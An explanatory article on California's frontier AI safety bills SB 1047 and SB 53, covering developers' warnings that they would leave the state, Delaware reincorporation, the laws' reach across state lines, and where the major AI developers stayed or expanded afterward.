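# Threats to leave California over frontier AI bills, and company moves out of Delaware

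## What a company can move, and which laws follow it

In 2024 and 2025 the California Legislature passed two bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in September 2024 and signed a milder successor, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a year later. Opponents of the bills warned that AI developers would leave the state. The press also reported that OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, had discussed leaving over a separate dispute about its corporate restructuring. In the same years several companies, including Tesla and SpaceX, moved their incorporation out of Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies. Most went to Texas or Nevada, and newspapers named the trend "DExit".

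People use "leaving" a state to describe different kinds of moves, with different laws at stake. Leaving Delaware usually means filing papers without moving anyone, while leaving California might require a company to move thousands of researchers, or only its chief executive.

### Five ways to leave a state

A company's legal home is the state that issued its corporate charter. Changing that state, called reincorporation, requires board and shareholder approval and some filings. The company does not need an office in the state, and many companies with a Delaware charter have none there.

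The headquarters is where executives run the business. A company can move it by relocating a small group of people and changing the address on its filings, and most of the staff may stay behind. Moving the staff is a separate and larger undertaking, since each employee decides whether to come along. Developers train and run their models in data centres, which are built where land and electricity are available, and engineers use them remotely. A company can also refuse to sell to people in a state, wherever its own offices are.

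Arguments about leaving California often confuse moving a headquarters with expanding elsewhere or withholding products from customers. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that established technology companies had already sought refuge from California, and named Apple, HP and Tesla. Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise did move their headquarters to Texas, but Apple kept its headquarters in Cupertino and added a campus for 3,000 employees in North Carolina. In the same letter, the firm warned that developers might stop offering their products in California, and cited as precedent Apple's and Meta's decisions to withhold some AI models from the European Union. Those decisions affected customers and did not involve moving a headquarters, since neither company was headquartered in Europe.

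### The internal affairs doctrine

The legal home matters because American courts apply its law to disputes among a company's directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the company operates. This rule is called the internal affairs doctrine.

Suppose a company has a Delaware charter and all 2,000 of its employees in San Francisco. A shareholder who thinks the board overpaid the chief executive sues under Delaware law, even if every board meeting took place in California and a California judge hears the case. An engineer who did not receive her overtime pay sues under California law. If the company swaps its Delaware charter for a Texas one, Texas law governs what the board does from then on, but the engineer's claim does not change.

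California makes a partial exception. Section 2115 of its Corporations Code applies some of the state's governance rules to companies incorporated elsewhere if they do more than half of their business in California and Californians hold more than half of their voting shares. Companies listed on a major stock exchange are exempt. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply the statute to a Delaware company in 2005, in *VantagePoint v. Examen*, so the rules that govern a private Delaware company that meets both tests may depend on where the shareholder sues.

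### What ties a company to each law

A law applies to a company because of some fact about the company, such as its charter, an employee, a sale, or charitable money it holds. Lawyers call this fact the connecting factor. For Delaware corporate law, the only connecting factor is incorporation in Delaware, so a company can leave that law by reincorporating elsewhere. Reincorporating does not free a company from a California statute on AI safety, because that statute does not depend on where the company is incorporated.

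Under California's charity law, the state's attorney general supervises nonprofits that hold charitable assets or operate in the state, including those chartered elsewhere. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, for example, has a Delaware charter and is based in San Francisco, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed its restructuring. Moving the office out of California would probably not have ended the state's interest, because money a nonprofit has already committed to charity remains committed after the staff leave.

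Different taxes depend on different connections to a state. California taxes most companies on a share of their income equal to the share of their sales made to customers in the state. A developer with 12 percent of its sales in California is taxed there on 12 percent of its income, whether its headquarters is in San Francisco or Austin. Payroll taxes depend on where employees work. Personal income tax depends on where a person lives, though non-residents also owe it on money they earn in the state. Delaware's annual franchise tax applies to companies chartered there and is capped at $250,000. A founder who moves to Texas can therefore change his own tax bill considerably while barely changing his company's California income tax.

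### Whom SB 1047 and SB 53 cover

Both AI bills define the companies they cover by what those companies have trained. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a developer as "a person that performs the initial training of a covered model", or one that does enough fine-tuning (further training on new data) of an existing covered model. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". "Person" here includes companies.

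The main threshold in each is 10^26 arithmetic operations during training. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early version of SB 1047 in spring 2024, it judged that only a handful of organisations could reach this amount. Wiener told the committee that the largest models up to then had probably used about 10^25, a tenth as much. The number came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government.

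| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 (vetoed) | SB 53, as signed in 2025 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations; from 2027 a state agency could reset the number | More than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other modifications |
| Money threshold | Training cost above $100 million | None for a "frontier developer"; annual revenue above $500 million, with affiliates, for a "large frontier developer" |
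| Fine-tuning another developer's model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | No separate threshold |
| Main duties | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; yearly outside audit; incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework (large developers); transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
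| Maximum civil penalty for developers | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Words limiting coverage to developers based or doing business in California | None in the definitions, duties or penalties | None |

SB 1047's penalties were much larger than SB 53's. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for a model risked up to $100 million for a first violation and up to $300 million for a later one, though only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. SB 53 originally set a maximum of $10 million, but late amendments cut it to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Since a large frontier developer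 has by definition more than $500 million in revenue, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The fine is therefore a weak reason to relocate, though a developer might still object to the disclosures or fear that stricter rules will follow.

Both bills also limited what a company could gain by restructuring. SB 53 counts the combined revenue of all companies under common control, so a developer cannot get below the $500 million threshold by moving its research into a small subsidiary in Nevada. SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard the corporate structure if affiliated companies had set it up to limit their liability unreasonably and that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties.

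Neither definition mentions a location. SB 53 uses the phrase "transacts business", but only in its whistleblower chapter, in a rule about which county's court may hear a request for an injunction. SB 1047 mentions harm "in the state" when it defines critical infrastructure. Neither passage determines which developers the bill covers.

The omission stands out next to California's other AI laws. SB 53's preamble describes an existing law on the disclosure of training data, which applies to systems that a developer makes "publicly available to Californians for use". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) adds that SB 942 applies to AI systems "publicly accessible in California" with more than a million monthly users, and SB 1001 to communications with "persons in California". It concludes that California's AI laws apply according to where users are and not where a company is registered. That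 is true of the laws it cites, but SB 53 has no such wording, so for that law the conclusion is a reasonable guess at how the state will proceed. New York's legislature was more careful with the RAISE Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares with the California law. It limited the bill it passed in 2025 to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

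### Would the law still apply after a move?

While SB 1047 was pending, Wiener and his opponents disagreed about whether it would still apply to companies that left California. When OpenAI suggested that companies would leave, he called it a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported, because the bill would still apply to businesses that offered services to Californians from a headquarters elsewhere. Andreessen Horowitz replied to an earlier statement of this view in a letter from early August 2024, which said that the bill did not require any link to California. Courts presume that a state's statutes stop at its borders unless the legislature has provided otherwise, so the firm argued that developers could avoid the bill's burdens by moving out. The letter concerned an earlier draft, but the legislature did not add such a requirement before it passed the bill, and SB 53 does not have one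 either.

The firm read the text correctly but was probably wrong about the consequence, because the presumption protects conduct outside the state, and a company that sells a chatbot subscription to someone in Fresno is acting inside it. Lawyers who advise companies on SB 53 have mostly assumed the same. According to a commentary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish client notes, the law is not expressly limited to developers based in California, and the state is likely to enforce it against companies that sell AI products there, as it does with other laws. Morrison Foerster (2025), a San Francisco law firm, addresses its advice to any company that "does business in California and develops foundation models". Neither is a court ruling, but a developer that planned its move around the opposite reading would be taking a considerable risk.

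A developer that moves its headquarters to Austin but keeps its researchers and customers in California changes almost nothing about how SB 53 applies to it. It still sells in the state, and the law still protects its employees there who report dangers. The move does narrow what the company can be sued over in California, from almost anything to matters connected with what it does in the state. Selling the model in question to Californians is very likely enough of a connection.

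If the staff leave as well and only the customers remain, whether California can still enforce the law may depend on the duty. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new model, and a release that includes California happens in California. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, even if those models have not been sold. If a company does all of its research in Texas, that duty concerns conduct in Texas, and a challenge to it would be stronger. SB 1047 would have been more open to such a challenge because several of its central duties applied before training began. A developer that also shut out Californian customers would still fit SB 53's literal definition of a frontier developer, having trained a frontier model, but the state would have little basis for enforcing the law against it. The developer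 would, however, lose its revenue from the most populous state in the country.

### The constitutional limit

A state law's reach depends on what the US Constitution allows as well as on what the legislature meant. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred from this that states may not enforce certain economic regulations, even where Congress has passed no law. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), quoting precedent, calls this rule, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, "a further, negative command". It applies most clearly to laws that favour local businesses over outsiders. SB 53 does not do that, since its heaviest burden falls on companies based in California.

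The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale within the state of certain pork from pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, and producers from other states sued. In effect, farmers in other states had to build their barns to California's standards if they wanted Californian customers. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected the producers' theories, noting that they did not claim it deliberately discriminated against out-of-state interests. The precedent is unpromising for a developer in Texas with users in Los Angeles.

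That decision does not settle the matter. First, the justices split over an older test, named after the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, under which a court may strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz counted a majority of justices who would keep that test and argued that SB 1047 failed it. Lawyers in a discussion the firm later published called the decision "very splintered" and a source of confusion. Second, the pork law regulated a sale in California, and SB 53 does not mention sales. California would have to argue that the law, as the state applies it, reaches only developers with a real presence or market there. The source of the ban on legislating for other states' territory is also disputed. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* traces it to several constitutional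 clauses besides the Commerce Clause, and says that few people have examined state AI laws on this ground.

One practical test is whether a company can treat each state's users differently. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on how reliably a service can identify a user's state. An essay from the Harvard Law Review adds that modern platforms can tailor their products to each state's law, which weakens the complaint that one state's rule governs the whole country. A frontier AI developer can block accounts in California or change a notice, but it cannot sensibly spend $100 million on training a separate model for each state. That was a fair objection to SB 1047, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It has much less force against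 SB 53, where most of the duties consist of publishing and reporting documents, because a safety framework takes the same work to write however many states require it.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has brought the out-of-state argument to court, against Colorado. It sued in April 2026 over a state law on discrimination by AI systems. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the company argued that the law applies to any system that affects even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer built it, and that compliance would mean redesigning or retraining Grok. The US Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, but on the ground of equal protection. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, counts the case as the first win for the department's task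 force on state AI laws. A win on equal protection would leave the question of out-of-state conduct open.

xAI is also fighting California's training-data law, the one that covers systems available to Californians. A federal district court refused to suspend that law, and California has asked the appeals court to uphold the refusal, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports.

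Federal preemption, a national rule that overrides state laws, would make a developer's location irrelevant to SB 53, and both California bills expressly give way to it. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI regulations. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the internal memo announcing it lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce among the grounds for suing states. By June the rest of the federal effort had fallen behind. The Washington Legal Foundation found that the Federal Communications Commission was still waiting for a Commerce Department review before it could consider a national disclosure standard, and that the Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late with a policy statement.

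### Where the developers are

The table is current as of early 2026. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft print their legal home on the cover of every annual report. Training sites are less certain because no developer publishes a full list. The last column names large sites that the companies or their suppliers have publicly linked to AI training, including some still under construction.

| Developer | Legal home | Headquarters | Main training sites |
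|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco, California | Abilene, Texas; Microsoft data centres in several states |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco, California | New Carlisle, Indiana (built by Amazon); Google data centres |
| Google (parent: Alphabet) | Delaware | Mountain View, California | Several linked sites, including Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio |
| Meta | Delaware | Menlo Park, California | New Albany, Ohio; Richland Parish, Louisiana |
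| Microsoft | Washington | Redmond, Washington | Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin; Atlanta, Georgia |
| xAI | Nevada | Palo Alto, California | Memphis, Tennessee, and nearby Mississippi |
| SpaceX (parent of xAI since February 2026) | Texas | Starbase, Texas | Those of xAI |

Google incorporated in California in 1998 and moved its legal home to Delaware in 2003, the year before it went public, but kept its headquarters in Mountain View. The other five developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, never incorporated in California. Microsoft moved its incorporation from Delaware to Washington in 1993, the kind of move now called DExit.

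None of the training sites in the table is in California either. The developers put their largest computing sites where they could get power and land, and SB 53 applies to whoever does the training, wherever the machines are. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do each have a headquarters, a large part of their research staff and many customers in California, so a threat to leave the state has to be about one of those.

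## Warnings that developers would leave over SB 1047

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In between, trade groups, a member of Congress, a consulting firm and OpenAI predicted that the bill would drive companies or people out of California. These were relocation warnings, or predictions about what others would do. In a relocation threat, a company says that it may move, and legislators can later check whether it did.

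### Who predicted what

The objections that legislators received in spring were often about matters other than developers leaving California. In May a coalition of industry groups sent the Senate Appropriations Committee a letter, which the software trade association SIIA (2024) posted. The coalition opposed making developers determine that a model was safe before training it, and argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that invests in early-stage startups, organised a letter from founders in June and claimed that the bill could send developers to jail. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) later listed the meaning of perjury among the points opponents had misrepresented.

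Chamber of Progress, a trade group that technology companies fund, called the bill's perjury clause "a surefire way to force developers to flee California" in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Drafts of the bill at that time required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. The group expected the companies to take their tax revenue with them, but did not specify whether "flee" meant moving a headquarters, a research team or only the founders. Legislators removed the clause, the group's most concrete reason for developers to leave, in August, before the final vote.

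Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She mainly argued that safety testing was immature and that the bill put open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to use, at risk. She also warned that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Her only example was Meta, which had decided a few weeks earlier to withhold a model from Europe.

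Other opponents soon repeated her sentence. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters, says that eight members of Congress used it almost word for word when they asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. OpenAI quoted it six days later. The three letters, all sent within two weeks, therefore contained the same prediction and were not three independent judgements.

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, predicted that the bill would "lead California’s world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Fortune reported that OpenAI had suggested companies would leave, but that suggestion was in the part of the letter that Kwon took from Lofgren. OpenAI (2024) described itself in the letter as a San Francisco company that shared concerns about California's technological lead, and it did not say that it would move. A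 legislator might still have heard a hint that it would, since OpenAI employed many of the engineers in question.

The consulting firm Encina Advisors made the most sweeping forecast, concluding in *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (12 August 2024) that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business coalition against the bill, publicised this finding in CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

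| Source | Date in 2024 | Who would leave | Kind of move | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Before the August amendments | Technology companies and developers | Not specified | Mainly the perjury clause |
| Lofgren, for the House Science Committee Democrats | 7 August | Companies | Changing the legal home, or withholding models from customers | Meta's decision about Europe |
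| Encina Advisors | 12 August | "Substantial portions" of AI-related industries | Closing, or moving operations | Legal uncertainty and the size of the industry |
| OpenAI | 21 August | Engineers and entrepreneurs | People moving away | Lofgren's letter |

None of the four warnings mentions a developer that planned to move out of California, and they describe different events. If Meta had withheld a model from Californians, Lofgren's warning would have come true, but Kwon's might not have, because every engineer could still have stayed in the state.

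### The Encina study

The six-page study does not name a client or funder. It is on the website of the California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a research group affiliated with the Chamber, and its file name includes "Job Killers", the Chamber's label for bills it particularly wants to defeat. The Chamber or its foundation probably commissioned the study, though Encina did not say so.

Much of the study describes the size of California's AI industry. Encina Advisors cited a Forbes list of the 50 most promising private AI companies, 32 of which were in California. It reported that startups in the San Francisco Bay Area received $27.4 billion of AI investment in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the world total. In one research industry, it found 111,259 people earning an average of $215,968 at 3,496 California workplaces, and it estimated that they paid about $1.86 billion a year in state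 income tax.

The reasons for leaving take up one page. Encina argued that startups could not be sure they fell below the bill's $100 million cost threshold, because it was unclear whether salaries or data counted towards it. It added that more startups would cross the separate computing threshold as computing power grew. Both points came from an interview Andreessen Horowitz published in June. For established companies, Encina cited research in which specially written prompts bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and other models. It inferred that developers might be unable to affirm that their models posed no unreasonable risk.

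The argument about startups was already weak when the study came out. A California Assembly committee analysis had described the threshold as $100 million in computing power, which leaves out salaries and data, and noted that only the legislature could change it. A model had to pass both thresholds, so cheaper computing would not by itself have brought more startups under the bill. A startup that spent over $10 million fine-tuning someone else's very large model had more cause for concern, but few could spend that much on one model.

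Encina had a stronger case about the large developers, since nobody could promise that a model would withstand every attack. Legislators partly addressed this objection later in August by changing the bill's standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care.

Even if the bill did create serious uncertainty, Encina needed some estimate of how companies would respond before it could forecast departures. It did not survey executives, compare the cost of complying with the cost of moving, or look at what companies did after earlier California laws. It also did not discuss whether a company that moved would still have to comply. It did observe that relocating to another state could be attractive because other states had AI clusters and moving there would cost less than moving overseas. That compares the costs of two ways of leaving, but a company deciding whether to leave would also want to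 know the cost of staying.

Encina conceded that the potential loss was "difficult" to quantify. Its section on taxes says only that California "could lose out" on revenue, but its headline conclusion uses the word "will." The CalChamber Alert repeated the conclusion and left out the concession.

The job and tax figures cover far more than the companies at issue. Encina took them from a federal category for research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic and laboratories unrelated to AI. The category probably misses many AI researchers at Google and Meta, because research isn't those companies' main business. OpenAI and Anthropic employed at most a few thousand people in 2024, compared with the 111,259 jobs in the figures.

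Encina's tax estimate, which treats every worker as single, comes to about $16,700 per person. At that rate, California would lose about $33 million a year in income tax if all the employees of a 2,000-person developer left. That loss would be noticeable, but it is less than 2 percent of the study's $1.86 billion total. The state would lose the full amount only if the whole research industry disappeared, and SB 1047 covered a handful of companies.

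Several other numbers are wrong or hard to reconcile. Encina described a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 percent, when it is 132 percent, and the Chamber's article repeated the mistake. The study also reports that Bay Area companies were responsible for 59 percent of American AI job postings, but that all of California had 15.31 percent. Encina did not explain the difference, but the first figure counts jobs by where the employer is and the second presumably by where the job is. If so, California's companies were already hiring many people in other states, which would have been useful to discuss in a study of relocation.

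### What a company would have gained by moving

A company could not have escaped SB 1047 by changing its legal home, the first of Lofgren's two possibilities. Most of the large developers in California already had Delaware charters when she wrote, so her warning, taken literally, had come true years earlier without causing researchers to move. She may have used "incorporate" loosely, to mean that founders would start new companies in other states, which is a more serious argument.

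Developers could have withheld models in California, as Meta had just done in Europe, without moving their offices or researchers. But this might not have exempted them from the bill. Wiener told Lofgren that a developer would avoid the bill only if it did no business in California at all. On that reading, the bill would still have applied to Meta if it withheld a model but kept selling advertisements from Menlo Park.

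Kwon's prediction that engineers would leave depended on their employers first cutting back or moving, because the bill put duties on companies and not their employees. Entrepreneurs had even less reason to leave, since nearly all of them were below the bill's thresholds.

Kwon's main request was that the federal government regulate frontier models instead. A federal law with the same duties would have burdened researchers in San Francisco just as much, but nobody could have avoided it by moving to another state. The argument that federal rules would prevent departures therefore holds only if companies could avoid California's law by moving. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a round-up by a supporter of the bill, complained that OpenAI repeated Lofgren's claim without giving evidence or explaining how the departures would happen.

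Wiener denied that developers could avoid the law by leaving California. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he gave OpenAI the same answer he had given Lofgren, and objected that Kwon had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". The Nation (2024) also cited the bill's reach in judging an exodus of AI companies unlikely. Gandhi (2024), who worked for Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that backed the bill, rejected the idea that the debate would decide whether AI development stayed in California in *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt*.

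Wiener's answer was probably right about any company that moved its headquarters but kept its Californian customers. He also told Lofgren that opponents had predicted departures before earlier California laws, including the one on data privacy, and had been wrong each time. The comparison supports him somewhat, but the privacy law had no penalties tied to the cost of training a model, so businesses' tolerance of it is limited evidence of how they would respond to SB 1047.

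Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed companies' talk of relocating on 29 August in Econ 102's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on AI's Moat, Risk, and SB 1047* (2024), a podcast episode with the economist Noah Smith. He regarded it as a negotiating tactic and not a genuine threat, according to an automated summary that Video Highlight published under the same title. This suggests that some developers had raised the possibility of moving, although the summary names none.

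Amodei ran a San Francisco company that expected to be covered by the bill, so he had to consider the same choice. He also had a reason to play down the remaining objections, because legislators had adopted many of the amendments Anthropic had asked for. In a letter to Newsom that month, excerpted in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, he wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. His remaining concerns were about enforcement before any harm had occurred, court orders and some smaller provisions. The round-up does not list companies leaving the state among his concerns.

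Elon Musk, who had already moved Tesla's headquarters to Texas, endorsed the bill on 26 August. He wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it, because he had long wanted AI regulated as a potential risk to the public. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, accused him of leaving California and then supporting a law that would hurt it. The round-up countered that xAI, Musk's AI company, was still in California. Musk's post did not mention relocation, so his support is weak evidence of what other founders would have done.

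### Founders and investors who never arrive

Opponents could have made a better argument than that existing companies would leave. Even if Newsom signed the bill and every large developer stayed, a founder might start her company in Austin because she expected California to pass a stricter law every year. An investor might prefer her to a rival in Oakland for the same reason, and a large laboratory might put its next 500 hires in Seattle. California would lose a good deal of business over a decade without any company leaving.

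Parts of this argument appear in several of the letters. Andreessen Horowitz wrote on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and innovation. On 6 August NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, warned the Assembly Appropriations Committee of harm to California's economy and pointed to the more than 4,200 AI startups in the state that had raised money since 2020. An industry coalition argued in a 23 August letter, posted by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), that the effects went "far beyond 'Big Tech'" to independent laboratories and academics. The Texas Public Policy Foundation promised in *The California Approach* that states like Texas would welcome the companies that California drove out.

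Wiener's reply does not fully answer this. He explained why a company covered by the bill could not escape it, but the Austin founder's company is not covered and may never be. Still, choosing Austin gains her little under SB 1047, because her company is exempt in either state while it is small and probably covered in either once it is large.

A founder might still leave California because she expects other laws, including laws on pay and income tax that do depend on where people work. She might also be mistaken about SB 1047. If she had heard from Y Combinator that the bill could put her in jail, she might have moved to Texas for that reason, whatever the final text said. Inaccurate warnings can therefore cause some of the departures they predict.

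This kind of loss is hard to measure because no one announces it. A researcher would have to track California's share of new AI companies, investment and jobs for several years, compare it with other states, and allow for housing costs and taxes. Encina Advisors reported that the Bay Area received 52.6 percent of world AI startup funding in 2023, which could serve as a baseline. A fall to 40 percent a few years after the bill took effect would have supported the opponents' forecasts but not proved them, since investors might have been drawn to a successful company in Paris or New York. Encina and OpenAI did not say how large a loss they expected or by when, so almost any later decline could have seemed to confirm their forecasts.

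### The veto

The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. At a San Francisco conference in mid-September, he said he worried that it could have a chilling effect on AI development, particularly on open-source work. That concern resembles the argument about founders and investors.

His veto message of 29 September, which the blogger thezvi quoted at length in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, gave other reasons. Newsom thought the key question was whether to regulate models by their cost and the computing power behind them or by their actual risks. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

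Newsom did not give relocation as a reason in his veto message. Like Encina, he said that California had 32 of the 50 leading AI companies, but he used the figure to show the state's lead in AI and did not predict that any of them would leave. He also accepted that California might need its own rules if Congress failed to act, which was the opposite of what OpenAI had asked for. The warnings may have influenced him in private, or made a veto easier to defend to business groups, but his stated reasons do not show either effect. In the press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations.

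The veto left the predictions untested, because each depended on the bill becoming law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept their headquarters in California in 2025, but Encina's forecast was about what would happen under SB 1047, so neither their staying nor a developer's departure that year would be evidence about its accuracy. A fair test required a California law on frontier models to be in force, and the state had none until SB 53. That law's penalties were so much smaller that even a clear result would have revealed little about the effects of SB 1047.

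## SB 53 and what developers did once it was law

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It was a test of whether a California law on frontier models would drive developers away, but legislators had by then dropped most of what the companies had objected to in 2024.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to recommend how California should regulate AI. Its final report in June 2025 stressed transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 the next month to incorporate its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

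The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's requirements for a shutdown capability and yearly outside audits, and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The remaining duties are mostly to publish and report, though the largest developers must also follow their published frameworks for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the final bill, the law also creates a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research.

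The state therefore holds large developers mainly to standards they wrote themselves. A company that expected SB 1047 to block one of its models had a serious reason to consider leaving California. Under SB 53, the company can release the same model if it publishes its assessment and follows its own framework.

### Relocation in the 2025 debate

On 11 August 2025, about a month before the Legislature's final vote, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced it would sign the European code and had already agreed to let a federal centre evaluate its models,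 so it stood to benefit from either route.

Lehane mentioned relocation in only one sentence, which urged the state to make sure startups did not face problems such as a liability regime that "pushes them out of California". He did not name SB 53, and the warning fits the law poorly, because only large developers pay its fines and it creates no liability regime for startups. He also compared heavy regulation of AI to the California Environmental Quality Act, which many people blame for slow construction in the state, and said California could end up lagging behind other states. He did not say OpenAI might move. Kwon had predicted a year earlier that SB 1047 would drive out engineers and entrepreneurs, so OpenAI's public warning had become much narrower.

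OpenAI got part of what it asked for. The signed law allows California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, to accept compliance with federal reporting rules in place of the state's if it finds the federal rules at least as strict. Signing the European code does not count as compliance with the state's rules.

In September 2025, Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers returned to the constitutional argument the firm had used against SB 1047, writing that many state AI bills risked violating the Commerce Clause. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that large business and technology groups still opposed SB 53 in the last week before the vote. Relocation had made headlines during the fight over SB 1047, but KQED's report did not mention any company that talked of leaving over SB 53. Lobbyists may have raised the possibility elsewhere.

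Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, the first large AI company to do so. Amodei told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its precise tests would soon have become outdated. He said SB 53 required disclosures that Anthropic already made while growing quickly, so other large companies could make them too. The endorsement was also convenient for Anthropic, since the law would demand little extra from it and would require its competitors to make the same disclosures.

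### The first year in force

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework written for the law. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had already published voluntary safety frameworks, so they could meet much of the new requirement by revising them. That was far less work than moving a research laboratory out of California.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's published framework called for. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework and said it had complied. A violation would carry a fine of at most $1 million.

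Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the clearest record, both kept their headquarters in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, lists Delaware as the company's state of incorporation and a San Francisco address for its principal offices. OpenAI kept its headquarters in the city's Mission Bay district and took much more space around it.

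xAI is a less tidy case, because its new parent, SpaceX, has its headquarters in Texas. The purchase is poor evidence of flight from SB 53, though. Musk had announced SpaceX's move to Texas in July 2024, before Wiener introduced the bill, and xAI's own headquarters was still in Palo Alto in early 2026.

It is harder to find out whether any developer has withheld a model from Californians, because a company can skip a launch without explaining why. In December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade association CCIA, still spoke of withdrawals as a possibility. He argued that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to pull out of difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may be true of state AI laws in general, but SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers.

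### Offices and staff

OpenAI made its largest new commitment to California seven weeks after the law took effect. On 19 February 2026 it signed a memorandum of lease for a five-building campus in Mountain View, near Google's headquarters, according to a county filing described in *OpenAI plants flag in Alphabet's backyard with nearly 450,000-square-foot Mountain View deal* (Sams, 2026, San Francisco Business Times). The lease runs for ten years. Briefly's *OpenAI signs South Bay office deal in huge expansion for tech company*, which excerpts a local newspaper report on the property records, adds that OpenAI may extend the lease twice, by six years each time, and has a right of first refusal to buy the buildings. With both extensions, the lease would run until about 2048.

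*It's the way we think*, an announcement by the landlord, TMG Partners, calls the deal a "long-term commitment". TMG had an interest in describing it that way, but the records of the term and the purchase right support the description.

| OpenAI office | Approximate size in square feet | Latest known deal |
|---|---|---|
| Mission Bay, San Francisco | More than 1 million in total | Sublease of Dropbox's former headquarters, March 2026 |
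| Mountain View, California | 439,000 to 450,000 | Ten-year lease, February 2026 |
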